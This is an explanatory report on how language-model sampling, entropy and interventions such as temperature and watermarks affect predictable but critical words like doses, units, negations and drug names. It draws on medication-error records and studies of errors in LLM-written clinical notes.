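# Predictable but critical words in language model output, and what sampling-time interventions do to them

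## How language models choose words, and what counts as a critical one

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate procedure then picks one. Developers and users often alter that procedure. They raise the temperature, which makes the output more varied, ban particular words, force the text into a fixed format, or embed a hidden statistical pattern that lets software later recognise the text as machine-written. These changes do little harm to most words in a reply, because most have acceptable substitutes, such as "begin" for "start". But a dose, a unit of measurement, a drug name or the word "not" has no such substitute, and the model is often nearly certain of these words.

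An instruction to a patient gives a concrete case:

> Take methotrexate 7.5 mg once weekly. Do not take it daily.

Methotrexate treats several cancers and, in weekly doses, rheumatoid arthritis and psoriasis. *Methotrexate Tablets, for oral use*, the current US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prescribing label, dated May 2026, gives the starting dose for adults with rheumatoid arthritis as 7.5 mg once weekly. In a box at the top, FDA warns that patients have died after mistakenly taking the tablets daily. Taking 7.5 mg daily adds up to 52.5 mg a week, and for rheumatoid arthritis the risk of serious adverse reactions increases at doses above 20 mg a week.

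### Tokens

The units are tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a group of digits or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, about 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3.1, and its tokenizer cuts all text into members of that list. One plausible split of the example is:

> Take / meth / ot / rex / ate / 7 / . / 5 / mg / once / weekly / . / Do / not / take / it / daily / .

That makes eighteen tokens for eleven words. Tokenizers keep common words whole and split rarer ones, so they split medical text more than most text. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Medical Text Summarization*, Balde, Roy and colleagues (2025) found that the Llama 3.1 tokenizer averaged 1.07 tokens per word in news articles and 1.21 in medical abstracts. It splits "corticosteroid" into c, ortic, oster and oid. *MedEIR* (2025) examines a search model whose tokenizer also splits drug names, turning "ibuprofen"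 into ib, up, ro and fen.

Once a model has produced the first piece of a word, it usually has few options for the rest. Only a handful of endings can follow "includ", an example from *LiteToken* (2026). More can follow "meth", which could begin either methotrexate or methadone, an opioid. The model may therefore choose between the drugs at the second piece, and after "ot" the rest of the word is nearly certain. Measuring uncertainty only at the first piece misses this later choice, and *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* (2025) found that such measurements consistently understate the uncertainty of the whole word.

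The rules for splitting numbers into tokens differ between model families. Alibaba's Qwen models give every digit its own token, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), whereas newer Llama models and OpenAI's open GPT models have a token for each number of one, two or three digits. The decimal point is commonly a separate token. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), 9.11 is split into 9, the point and 11, and in *On the Convergence of Large Language Model Optimizer for Black-Box Network Management* (2025), −32.7914 becomes five tokens, one of them the point.

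One token can separate 7.5 mg from 75 mg, but its position depends on the model. A Qwen model that has written "7" then chooses between "." and "5". A newer Llama model makes this choice one step earlier, between "7" and "75". The wrong number would not look absurd, because the same FDA label gives 75 mg once weekly as the top of the dose range for mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma of the skin.

The word "not" is normally a single token too. In a contraction it can shrink to 't. *TokSuite* (2025) documents that some tokenizers make this 't a separate token, so that "can't" is "can" plus one token.

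### From scores to a choice

Suppose the model has produced "Take methotrexate 7.5" and has to continue. Its layers turn the text so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and a final layer converts that list into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can take any value, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

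Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the logits are 10 for "mg", 5.3 for "milligrams" and 3.1 for "mcg" (micrograms), with all others too low to matter. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.990, 0.009 and 0.001, which form the next-token distribution at this position. Because softmax is exponential, the 4.7-point lead of "mg" over "milligrams" becomes odds of about 110 to one.

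Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so with these invented figures it would choose "mcg" about once in a thousand draws, even with no settings changed. The written dose would then be a thousandth of the intended one. After each choice, the system adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces an end marker.

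Ordinary decoding does not go back to revise a token, so an early substitution stays in the text and shifts the probabilities of later tokens. This effect is called prefix drift. In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that writes "session" instead of "meeting". The change is harmless in itself, but it makes the model follow the source document less closely, and a few words later the model can write "May 21" instead of "May 12".

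### Entropy

Entropy puts a number on how spread out the distribution is:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

For the unit after "7.5", the three terms are 0.010, 0.042 and 0.007, and the entropy is 0.059. The first word of the instruction is less predictable: "Take" might have a probability of 0.4, "Start" 0.3, "Begin" 0.2 and "Use" 0.1. The terms are then 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230, and the entropy is 1.28. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely options that would be just as uncertain, which is easier to interpret. It is about 1.06 for the unit and 3.6 for the opening verb. Entropy is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all tokens, and with 128,000 tokens that maximum is 11.8.

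Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that entropy is a property of the position, not of the token chosen there. A model may be nearly certain to choose "not" after "Do" but have only an even chance of choosing it after "is". In the mathematical reasoning they analysed, over half of all positions had an entropy close to zero, and the tokens with the lowest values were often word endings, code fragments and parts of formulas.

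The entropy also doesn't depend on which token has which probability. Swapping the probabilities of "milligrams" and "mcg" in the example leaves the entropy at 0.059, although it makes the wrong unit nine times as likely.

### Critical tokens

A critical token is one whose replacement by a fluent alternative would change what a reader does. Where several tokens carry the meaning together, as in a drug name, the whole run is a critical span. Whether a token is critical depends on the reader and can't be determined from the model's probability distribution. In a dosing instruction, replacing "weekly" with "daily" would lead the patient to take seven times as much of the drug, whereas replacing "Take" with "Use" would change nothing. The definition requires a fluent alternative because a garbled word would probably stop the reader, while a plausible wrong number such as "75" would not.

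Researchers who check translations make a similar distinction. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) defines critical errors as those with real-world consequences: altered names, flipped negations, wrong numbers, dates or units, new or missing health risks, and toxic language that the translation adds or removes. Differences in style and small rewordings do not count as critical.

A fixed list of phrases is a cruder way to identify critical words. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) scores medical advice by risk, with a weight of 2.5 for "insulin" or "warfarin", 2.0 for "double the dose", and 1.2 for both "do not take this medication" and "definitely". A weight of 1.2 seems far too low for the "not" in the methotrexate instruction. The problem arises because each phrase has a fixed weight, regardless of what would happen if the phrase were different.

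People and models also disagree about importance until someone writes the criteria down. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two frontier models grade the importance of various clinical details. The models' agreement was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). With a written rubric, a different pair of models grading a larger set of details reached 0.66.

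How critical a word is also depends on whether the surrounding text repeats its information. In the clinical notes that Fox and colleagues mapped, about a third of the facts appeared more than once. "Do not take it daily" backs up "once weekly" in this way, so an error in either phrase creates a contradiction that a careful patient might notice, whereas nothing in the text backs up the decimal point.

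Research on reasoning also uses the phrase "critical token" in other senses. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) applies it to tokens that lead a model's reasoning to a wrong answer, and Wang and colleagues apply "critical" to high-entropy forks, which are nearly the opposite of a predictable word like "mg". *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) is closer to the definition by consequence. It calls a token critical if the model no longer reaches the correct answer after swapping in any of the likely alternatives and writing on from there. Under this test, a token isn't critical if the later text can recover from a wrong choice, which suits a maths problem better than a dose.

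### Predictable or open, critical or harmless

Certainty and consequence vary separately, so a token can fall into any of four groups.

| | Harmless | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | "it" in "Do not take it daily" | "mg" after "7.5"; "not" after "once weekly. Do" |
| Open | "Take", where "Start" or "Use" would serve | the dose, when the prompt names the drug but not the disease |

When a prompt asks for a starting dose of methotrexate without naming the disease, several answers can be reasonable. The FDA label recommends starting at 7.5 mg a week for rheumatoid arthritis but 10 to 25 mg a week for psoriasis. Naming the disease in the prompt may make the dose predictable.

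When several words could plausibly come next, the choice among them often does no harm. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared high-entropy tokens with the tokens that plan a solution, and found that fewer than a tenth of the high-entropy ones were planning tokens. Many of the rest were variations in phrasing or calculation that didn't change the line of reasoning. Many predictable tokens aren't critical either. A rule that protects every low-entropy position would cover "mg", but also "it" and many commas, and it would miss a dose that the model is uncertain about.

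Low entropy also doesn't show that the word is right. It measures the model's confidence, and *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can produce nonsense confidently. A model that reliably continues "methotrexate 7.5 mg once" with "daily" has low entropy at that word and is dangerously wrong. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that a significant share of hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) occur at high certainty even when the model has the knowledge to answer correctly.

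An error can become predictable once it has started. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) tested whether entropy could separate false tokens from sound ones in replies from Mistral 7B and three Llama 2 models, using annotations that marked the false passages. Entropy did fairly well on the first token of a false passage, scoring near 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, though results varied a lot between replies. On the tokens that followed, it was barely better than chance. If a model wrongly continues "meth" as "methadone", any warning in the entropy is likely to come where the wrong name diverges from the right one, and the rest of the wrong name can be as predictable as the rest of the right one.

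### Where interventions act

A sampling-time intervention changes how a model chooses tokens during generation without changing its weights. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys many of these methods, which act at different points in the generation step.

Steering acts earliest, adding a direction (a list of numbers) to the model's hidden states to push the output toward some style or behaviour, which changes the logits. Contrastive decoding works on the logits themselves. It computes two sets, for instance with and without a source document, and boosts the tokens that score higher in one set than in the other.

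*Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (2023) describes logit bias, which adds a fixed amount to the logits of tokens the user picks, positive to make them more likely or negative to make them less likely. Temperature divides all logits by the same number before softmax. A value below 1 sharpens the distribution, and a value above 1 flattens it.

Truncation discards unlikely tokens before one is sampled. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, and min-p keeps every token at least a set fraction as probable as the top one. Forced formats instead remove tokens that would break a required syntax such as JSON. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists this as grammar-constrained decoding.

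Watermarks use a secret key to leave a pattern in the text that a detector can find. A distortionary watermark changes the next-token distribution even when averaged over keys, typically by raising the logits of a subset of tokens chosen with the key. A distribution-preserving watermark keeps that average unchanged and uses the key instead of chance to pick a token from the distribution.

These calculations account for meaning only where a person has built it in, for example by choosing which tokens to bias. Ye and colleagues use the term "factual decision points" for the places where a model must produce the one name, date or number that its source supports, and they observe that a watermark's signal does not explicitly take facts into account. Temperature doesn't either. It divides the logits of "mg" and "mcg" by the same number as those of "Take" and "Start". A large lead in the logits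 gives "mg" some protection, but that lead reflects the model's confidence rather than the consequences for the patient.

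## Which words cause harm when they are wrong: evidence from medication errors and clinical summaries

Pharmacists, hospitals and drug regulators were collecting reports of harmful wording mistakes long before language models existed. These reports show which small changes in a text have injured patients. Because people made the mistakes, by misreading, miscopying or miscalculating, the reports cannot be used to estimate how often a model would make them.

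### Numbers, decimal points and units

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP, 2024), a US organisation that collects reports of drug errors, publishes a list of notations that people have misread with harmful or potentially harmful results. A reader who overlooks the decimal point reads "1.0 mg" as 10 mg and ".5 mg" as 5 mg, so ISMP tells prescribers to write "1 mg" and "0.5 mg". Readers have also mistaken the U in "4U" for a zero and given 40 units. Without a space before the dose, "propranolol20 mg" looks like 120 mg because the final "l" resembles a 1. The list also includes µg, the symbol for micrograms, which people mistake for mg. ISMP Canada's *ISMPC List of Dangerous Abbreviations* describes the result as a thousandfold overdose.

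In these cases the prescriber wrote the right dose and the reader misread it. A language model could lead to the same error by writing "1.0" instead of "1", or "µg" instead of "mcg". The two forms mean the same thing, so a fact check would pass both, but the choice can still be critical because it can change what the reader does.

The ISMP list does not include error counts. Tse and Tuthill (2021), in *Incidence of paediatric 10-fold medication errors in Wales*, counted overdoses and underdoses of at least tenfold among children under 16. Paediatricians and hospital pharmacists reported 50 errors over two years, or one for every 3,797 hospital admissions. The true number is probably higher, since someone had to notice and report each error. Of the 50 errors, 43 were overdoses. Staff caught 30 before they reached the child. The other 20 reached the child, and five of these caused temporary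 harm. One child needed intensive care, and all five recovered.

Unit errors can be just as large. In an alert about semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, FDA describes patients who injected five to 20 times the intended dose. They had compounded versions, which pharmacies mix themselves and often supply in vials, with doses in milligrams, millilitres or the "units" marked on an insulin syringe. One provider meant to prescribe 0.25 mg, which was 5 units of that product, but wrote 25 units. Confusing milligrams with millilitres would produce this error, because 0.25 ml fills an insulin syringe to the 25-unit mark. Another provider wrote 20 units instead of 2, and three patients had nausea and vomiting after receiving ten times the intended dose.

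A wrong number in a dose is harder to notice when the drug is also sold in that strength. Pharmacy Times' *Preventing 10-fold dosage errors* attributes some mix-ups to manufacturers selling one drug in strengths ten times apart. For example, pharmacies have dispensed 20 mg tablets of the antipsychotic aripiprazole to patients who should have had 2 mg, and neither the label nor the tablet looked unusual.

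### Weekly and daily

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviewed methotrexate after Spain raised the problem of accidental daily dosing in 2018. EMA's *Assessment report* (2019) covers 785 European reports of medication errors with the drug over about five years. In 146 of them, the patient took it daily instead of weekly. All but two of these cases were serious, and 29 patients died. The median daily dose was 10 mg, or 70 mg a week, compared with a usual weekly dose of 7.5 to 25 mg for rheumatoid arthritis. Where the duration was known, half of the patients had taken it daily for eight days or less.

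Serious cases are more likely to be in such a database, so the share of all patients making this mistake who die of it may be lower than a fifth. The reports also don't show how common the mistake is. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) knew of only 11 British reports of serious toxicity from daily dosing between 2006 and July 2020, according to its *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020). But *Implementation status of safety measures to prevent errors with non-oncologic methotrexate* cites a US analysis in which an algorithm detected errors in 0.4% of the methotrexate packages dispensed by pharmacies.

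Many of EMA's cases had causes other than a wrong word. For example, some patients confused their methotrexate tablets with folic acid, which doctors often prescribe alongside it. In other cases, someone wrote "daily" on the package although the prescription was for weekly use, or made an error when dictating the medical record. One computer-generated prescription gave only "M" for the day, and a health worker read it as "morning" instead of "Monday". MHRA now asks prescribers to write the weekday in full, which would also expose a wrong "daily". That mistake still happens. In December 2025, The Pharmaceutical Journal's *GPhC writes to pharmacy teams after methotrexate dispensed* reported that the British pharmacy regulator had learned of a patient's methotrexate that had been labelled for once-daily use.

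Weekly schedules are uncommon, so patients and staff can easily assume a daily one. Language models learn from text with the same imbalance, so they may give "daily" a high probability even where "weekly" is correct, particularly when the prompt omits the schedule.

### Drug names

Confusion between similar drug names affects at most 0.0022% of all prescriptions, about one in 45,000, but accounts for between 6.2% and 14.7% of medication errors, according to estimates in *The problem of look-alike, sound-alike name errors* (2021).

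The consequences depend on which drug replaces which. *A Fatal Fate* (Khan, Batool and colleagues, 2022) describes a 75-year-old woman in Karachi who took 200 mg of methotrexate because a pharmacist misunderstood a prescription for methylcobalamin, a form of vitamin B12. She developed bleeding mouth ulcers, kidney failure and sepsis. The *KHP Medicines Safety Newsletter January 2025* (King's Health Partners, 2025) describes a patient awaiting surgery who received the sedative dexmedetomidine instead of the steroid dexamethasone. The patient became drowsy and needed oxygen, and the operation was delayed.

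Some confused drug names share a long beginning. MHRA's *Recent drug name confusion* (2013) warns about mercaptamine and mercaptopurine, after a doctor mistakenly prescribed mercaptopurine to a nine-month-old. Other confused names have less in common, such as propranolol and prednisolone, which The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA issues call to remain ‘vigilant’ with commonly confused drug names* lists among six pairs linked to reports of harm.

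These lists are an imperfect guide to which drug names a language model would substitute for each other. People can mix up drugs by misreading handwriting or taking the wrong box from a shelf, but a model generating text does neither. It may instead substitute drugs that appear in similar sentences, such as two treatments for the same disease.

### Negation and sides of the body

Official records contain much less about the word "not", perhaps because reporting systems sort errors by drug and type of incident. The ISMP list has a few relevant entries. Readers have taken "NoAC", short for new oral anticoagulant, to mean "no anticoagulant", which could leave a patient without a needed blood thinner. They have also read "Na bicarbonate" (sodium bicarbonate) as "no bicarbonate" and mistaken the signs > and < for each other.

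Mistakes about the side of the body are counted more clearly. The English health service keeps a list of "never events", serious incidents that proper precautions should prevent. NHS England's *Never Events framework consultation 2024* page gives a provisional count of 403 such events for the year to March 2026. The largest group, at 166, was wrong-site surgery, which also includes operations on the wrong patient. Within it were 40 procedures, 30 injections and six incisions on the wrong side or site. The figures don't separate wrong sides from other wrong locations, or errors in the written record from errors made in the operating room.

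### Errors in notes written by language models

These records come from human work. The most detailed evidence on whether language models make similar mistakes comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They studied the task of an AI scribe, software that turns a conversation between doctor and patient into a clinical note. They ran 18 experiments, each on 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations, varying the prompt or the workflow between experiments. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the notes in all but one experiment, which assessed notes written by clinicians.

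Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They counted a sentence as hallucinated if the transcript did not support it, and as a major error if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) were hallucinated, and 84 of those were major errors, roughly one for every five notes.

The doctors classed 82 of the 191 as fabrications, information with no basis in the transcript. Another 56, or about 30%, were negations, in which the note denied a clinically relevant fact. The rest mixed up unrelated topics or invented a cause for a condition. Asgari and colleagues considered the negations the most worrying type. Most of them were in the plan, the part of the note that tells patients and colleagues what to do next, and someone who had not heard the consultation would struggle to tell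 whether the denial was true. The categories don't separate out wrong doses or drug names, most of which would probably count as fabrications.

Omissions were more common than hallucinations but less often serious. The notes omitted 3.45% of the transcript sentences, and the doctors rated 17% of these omissions as major, compared with 44% of the hallucinations.

The overall hallucination rate depends heavily on which experiments it includes. One experiment, in which the model extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from them, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, 25 of them major. A later prompt told the model to include all important negations, preserve quantities and list each medicine with its dose and frequency. It produced one major hallucination in 25 notes, down from four with an earlier prompt, though such small numbers could easily differ by chance. All the authors worked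 for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the starting prompts, so they had a commercial interest in good results.

GPT-4 also ran at temperature 0, which makes a model take its most probable token at each step. A random draw of an unlikely word therefore can't explain the errors. When a note wrongly denied a symptom, each token of the denial was the most probable one under the model.

Other studies report very different rates. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, gives a range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Part of the spread may come from how researchers calculate the rate. The 191 hallucinated sentences found by Asgari and colleagues make up 1.47% of all sentences, but average 0.42 per note. The checklist also cites a review of 30 summarisation studies, only one of which had analysed the risk to patients.

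Some models also get the side of the body wrong. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested summaries of reports on mechanical thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a clot from an artery in the brain. Four of the models had hallucination rates of 23 to 25%. Naming the wrong side accounted for 45% of the hallucinations, and naming the wrong vessel as reopened accounted for another 31%. The paper suggests that the models mixed up these terms because radiology reports repeat them so often. If so, a word can be common in the source and still be hard to copy correctly.

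In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, clinicians rated summaries by physicians and by a model on a scale from 1 to 5. Physicians' summaries received the top mark for correctness in 91% of ratings, and the model's in 65%. The average correctness scores were much closer, at 4.90 for physicians and 4.52 for the model. The average patient safety scores were 4.50 for physicians and 4.06 for the model.

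### Why overlap scores barely register these errors

Having doctors read every sentence is expensive, so researchers often use automatic scores. ROUGE is a family of scores that compare a generated text with a reference text by counting shared words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. In their common balanced form, both use the same formula:

score = 2m / (a + b)

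Here m is the number of shared items, and a and b are the numbers of items in the two texts. The methotrexate instruction has eleven words, counting "7.5" as one word and ignoring punctuation and capitals. Changing "7.5" to "75" leaves ten shared words, so ROUGE-1 is 20/22, or 0.91. Deleting "not" also leaves ten shared words, but the altered text has ten words, so the score is 20/21, or 0.95.

| Change to "Take methotrexate 7.5 mg once weekly. Do not take it daily." | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
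|---|---|---|
| First "Take" becomes "Use" | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| "7.5" becomes "75" | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| "mg" becomes "mcg" | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| "weekly" becomes "daily" | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| "not" disappears | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Safe rewording: "Use 7.5 mg methotrexate once a week, never every day." | 0.38 | 0.11 |

A tenfold overdose scores no worse on ROUGE-1 than writing "Use" for "Take", and dropping "not" scores better than either. ROUGE-2 penalises the two dangerous changes slightly more than the change to "Use", but only because they fall mid-text and break two word pairs, while changing the first word breaks one. The safe rewording gets by far the lowest score on both measures. In a 300-word summary, one wrong digit would lower ROUGE-1 only to about 0.997.

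ROUGE compares words by spelling and counts every word equally. BERTScore compares words by meaning instead, but Asgari and colleagues name both scores as poorly suited to medical text. A study of sampling methods that reports only such averages could therefore miss a rise in dosing errors.

An alternative is to have another language model check the text, but smaller models have done badly at this. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, gave 15 models pairs of clinical notes in English, Chinese or Japanese. The notes in each pair differed by one sentence, which was correct in one note and wrong in the other. In one pair, the two sentences named different bacteria. The models saw each note separately and had to decide whether it contained an error. Random guessing would get both notes right in about a quarter of pairs, and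 13 of the 15 models did worse.

The models did worse than chance because they tended to give both notes the same answer. In most of the pairs where a model flagged both notes, it correctly identified the sentence containing the error in the faulty note but also reported an error in the correct note. Standard scores don't reveal this problem. A model that reports an error every time gets an F1 score (a common measure of detection accuracy) of 0.67 on a balanced set, even though it can't tell the notes in any pair apart. The models had between 3 and 70 billion parameters, so the largest current systems may do better. The test errors also concerned clinical judgement, such as a wrong diagnosis, so the results don't directly measure how well models detect a missing "not" or a changed digit.

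### Classes of critical words

The records and annotation studies support seven classes of critical words, but they do not show that sampling causes errors in any of them. People made the mistakes in the pharmacy and hospital records, and Asgari and colleagues kept GPT-4's sampling settings fixed. Each example below involves one changed or missing token, although the exact tokens depend on the model. When one drug name is mistaken for another, the decisive token is the first one that differs between the two names.

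| Class | One-token error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "2 units" becomes "20 units" | Ten times the dose; FDA reports nausea and vomiting in three semaglutide patients |
| Decimal point | "7.5 mg" becomes "75 mg" | Ten times the dose |
| Unit | "mcg" becomes "mg" | A thousand times the dose |
| Frequency | "weekly" becomes "daily" | Seven times the weekly dose; EMA counted 29 deaths in 146 methotrexate cases |
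| Drug name | "methylcobalamin" becomes "methotrexate" | A toxic drug instead of a vitamin; Khan and colleagues describe kidney failure and sepsis |
| Negation | "Do not take it daily" becomes "Do take it daily" | A warning becomes an instruction to overdose |
| Side of the body | "left knee" becomes "right knee" | A procedure on the healthy side |

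## How predictable critical words are: measurements of token entropy

In measurements, digits and symbols in mathematical reasoning generally have low entropy, but many names, dates and disease terms don't. Software therefore can't find every critical word by calculating the entropy at each step of generation and looking for low values. The design of SWEET, a watermark for computer code, is roughly based on the assumption that critical words have low entropy. It leaves the model's choice alone wherever the entropy is below a threshold.

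### Digits and symbols in mathematical reasoning

Wang and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen3-8B problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and calculated the entropy at more than a million positions in its answers. Entropy was below 0.01 at 50.64% of positions and above 0.672 at 20%. If just two tokens are possible, an entropy of 0.01 means the less likely one has a probability of about 0.0013, so sampling would pick it about once in 770 draws. An entropy of 0.672 means a split of about 60 to 40.

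The researchers also averaged the entropy for each token that occurred more than 100 times. The tokens "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose" had some of the highest averages. These words connect two parts of an argument or open a new one.

Two later studies looked at models that store their numbers in only four bits, which saves memory and time but makes the calculations less exact. *ReSET* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted 1.5 million tokens from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model by entropy, and *ReQAT* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted a similar number. In both studies, digits and operators such as plus signs were at the low end, and connecting phrases were at the high end. The two papers share several authors and methods, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

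*ReQAT* also tested whether predictable tokens matter. At each step, Lee and colleagues added noise to the logits of either the quarter of predictions with the lowest entropy or the quarter with the highest. Noise at low-entropy positions greatly reduced the models' scores on AIME problems, often because one wrong digit or operator made everything after it wrong. Noise at high-entropy positions had a much smaller effect, often changing the wording of an explanation but not the answer. The noise was proportional to each logit, so it may not have been equally strong in the two groups, but the result fits the idea that predictable tokens can be critical.

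Four-bit storage has a similar effect on these tokens. At low-entropy positions, it almost never changed which token was most probable, but it substantially increased the total probability of the others. In an example from *ReSET*, the correct word, "three", was still the most probable, but the model sampled "four" and went on to a wrong answer.

Mathematics is a favourable case for the assumption that critical words are predictable. Only one number can correctly follow "12 + 5 =", and a competent model will be nearly certain of it. A drug dose is predictable only if the prompt states it or the model has learned it.

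### Facts and disease terms

Ye and colleagues measured the entropy of facts that the prompt did state. They gave models a paragraph from Wikipedia and asked for facts in it, which could be numbers, dates, identifiers such as the names of court cases, or descriptions such as "relatively minor". They compared the mean entropy of the factual tokens with a SWEET threshold of 0.695. Many factual tokens were above the threshold, so SWEET could have altered them. They explain that several numbers or dates can be plausible even though the source supports only one. The comparison plots the mean for each type of fact, which a few very uncertain tokens can raise, so it doesn't reliably show what share of the tokens SWEET could alter.

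Medical terms show a larger gap. *Factuality Beyond Coherence* (Hastuti, Rajagede and colleagues, 2025) tested watermarks on medical language models, mainly Meditron-7B, a version of Llama 2 with extra medical training. The abstract calls critical medical terminology low-entropy. But in the paper's measurements on human-written answers, common disease terms such as "pain", "infection" and "cancer" generally had entropy between 2 and 4, while most tokens had low entropy. The paper's SWEET threshold was 0.9, so a typical disease term would have been well above it.

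The choice of text may explain part of this. People often pick words to which a model assigns low probability, so its predictions tend to be less certain on human writing than on its own. Disease terms also appear in sentences that leave many options open. Dozens of conditions could follow "this can be a sign of", and the model can't reliably predict which one the writer had in mind.

### Whether the figures can be compared

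Entropy is in nats when calculated with natural logarithms and in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms. One bit equals 0.693 nats. Wang and colleagues and both four-bit studies write "log" without a base, and Hastuti and colleagues give no unit for the entropy of the disease terms. The values are probably in nats, since machine learning software uses natural logarithms by default. For each value, the table shows how many equally likely options would have the same entropy, first assuming nats and then assuming bits.

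| Measurement | Value | Options if in nats | Options if in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level exceeded by a fifth of tokens, Wang and colleagues | 0.672 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Level exceeded by a fifth of tokens, Lee and colleagues in *ReSET* | about 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| SWEET threshold, Ye and colleagues | 0.695 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| SWEET threshold, Hastuti and colleagues | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Disease terms, Hastuti and colleagues | 2 to 4 | 7 to 55 | 4 to 16 |

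The disease terms are above both thresholds whichever units the researchers used. Even if the 2 is in bits, it equals 1.39 nats, which is still above 0.9.

The studies' entropy values wouldn't be fully comparable even in the same units. Wang and colleagues calculated entropy after dividing the logits by the temperature, which they set to 1. Ye and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.7, and if they calculated entropy after dividing by it, their values would be lower than at 1. The models also differ in age and training. It is therefore safer to compare kinds of words within one study than to compare exact values between studies.

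### Why similar words differ in entropy

A position can have high entropy because the model could word the same fact in several ways. Suppose a prompt gives the dose of methotrexate as 7.5 mg once weekly, and the model has written "Take methotrexate". The next token could be "7", "once" or "at", and all three can lead to a correct instruction. If their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.03, above both SWEET thresholds. The "7" is then a critical token at a high-entropy position, although only the wording is uncertain. The danger at such a position depends on how much probability the wrong numbers have, which entropy doesn't measure.

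Ye and colleagues' test design may have raised entropy in this way. Every paragraph contained at least three facts of the same type, and a question could ask for several of them. A model that had to report three blood glucose readings might have been able to start with any of them.

Averaging entropy over the tokens of a name can hide the one uncertain token. If the four tokens of "methotrexate" had entropies of 0.10, 0.65, 0 and 0, with the choice between methotrexate and methadone at the second, the average would be 0.19, which looks safe. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) suggests that the decisive token often comes after the first. It examines cases in which models that always took the most probable token gave a wrong answer despite knowing the right one. In about 80% of these cases, the first token could have begun the correct answer and the text diverged later. In the rest,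 the first token already matched no form of the correct answer.

A token's entropy also depends on the passage around it. In *ReSET*, Lee and colleagues divided the models' reasoning into steps and averaged the token entropy within each. In one solution the average was 0.3 at step 45 and 0.9 at step 70. The entropy of both usually predictable and usually uncertain tokens rose and fell with the step's average. Digits were below the fixed threshold of about 0.6 in low-entropy steps but could exceed it in high-entropy ones. In one example, the entropy of a "7" was above the threshold but below the average for its step.

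Lee and colleagues responded by comparing each token's uncertainty with that of its step when the step was uncertain, and adjusted the temperature accordingly. That may work for mathematics, where a digit usually remains more predictable than the words around it. In medical text, however, a dose could be the most uncertain word in an otherwise predictable sentence, and a threshold relative to the sentence would then classify it as an open choice.

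### High entropy without consequences

In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, fewer than a tenth of the high-entropy tokens helped plan the solution. The study counted the top 30% of tokens by entropy as high-entropy and identified planning by phrases of three to five words that recur across many solutions, such as "let's try a different approach". Most tokens in these phrases had high entropy, but high entropy was still a poor way to find planning. The other high-entropy tokens included many rewordings but weren't all harmless, because the study classed every calculation as non-planning, and a wrong digit would be in that group too.

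Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, tested directly whether replacing high-entropy tokens changes a model's final answer. Their models decided whether pairs of numbers in Chinese company reports referred to the same fact. For each answer, the researchers took the five highest-entropy positions, replaced the token at each with three likely alternatives in turn, and had the model continue ten times from each replacement. They counted a position as decisive if more than half of the continuations from at least one alternative reached a different final answer.

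The test was meant to exclude positions where the options are nearly synonymous, such as "company" and "company's". The tokens that passed for the best-performing model included "different", "not" and "no". A negation can therefore be both uncertain and decisive, unlike the "not" in "once weekly. Do not take it daily", which is nearly certain. But the researchers tried only the five most uncertain positions in each answer, so their method could not have found a critical word that the model predicted with high confidence.

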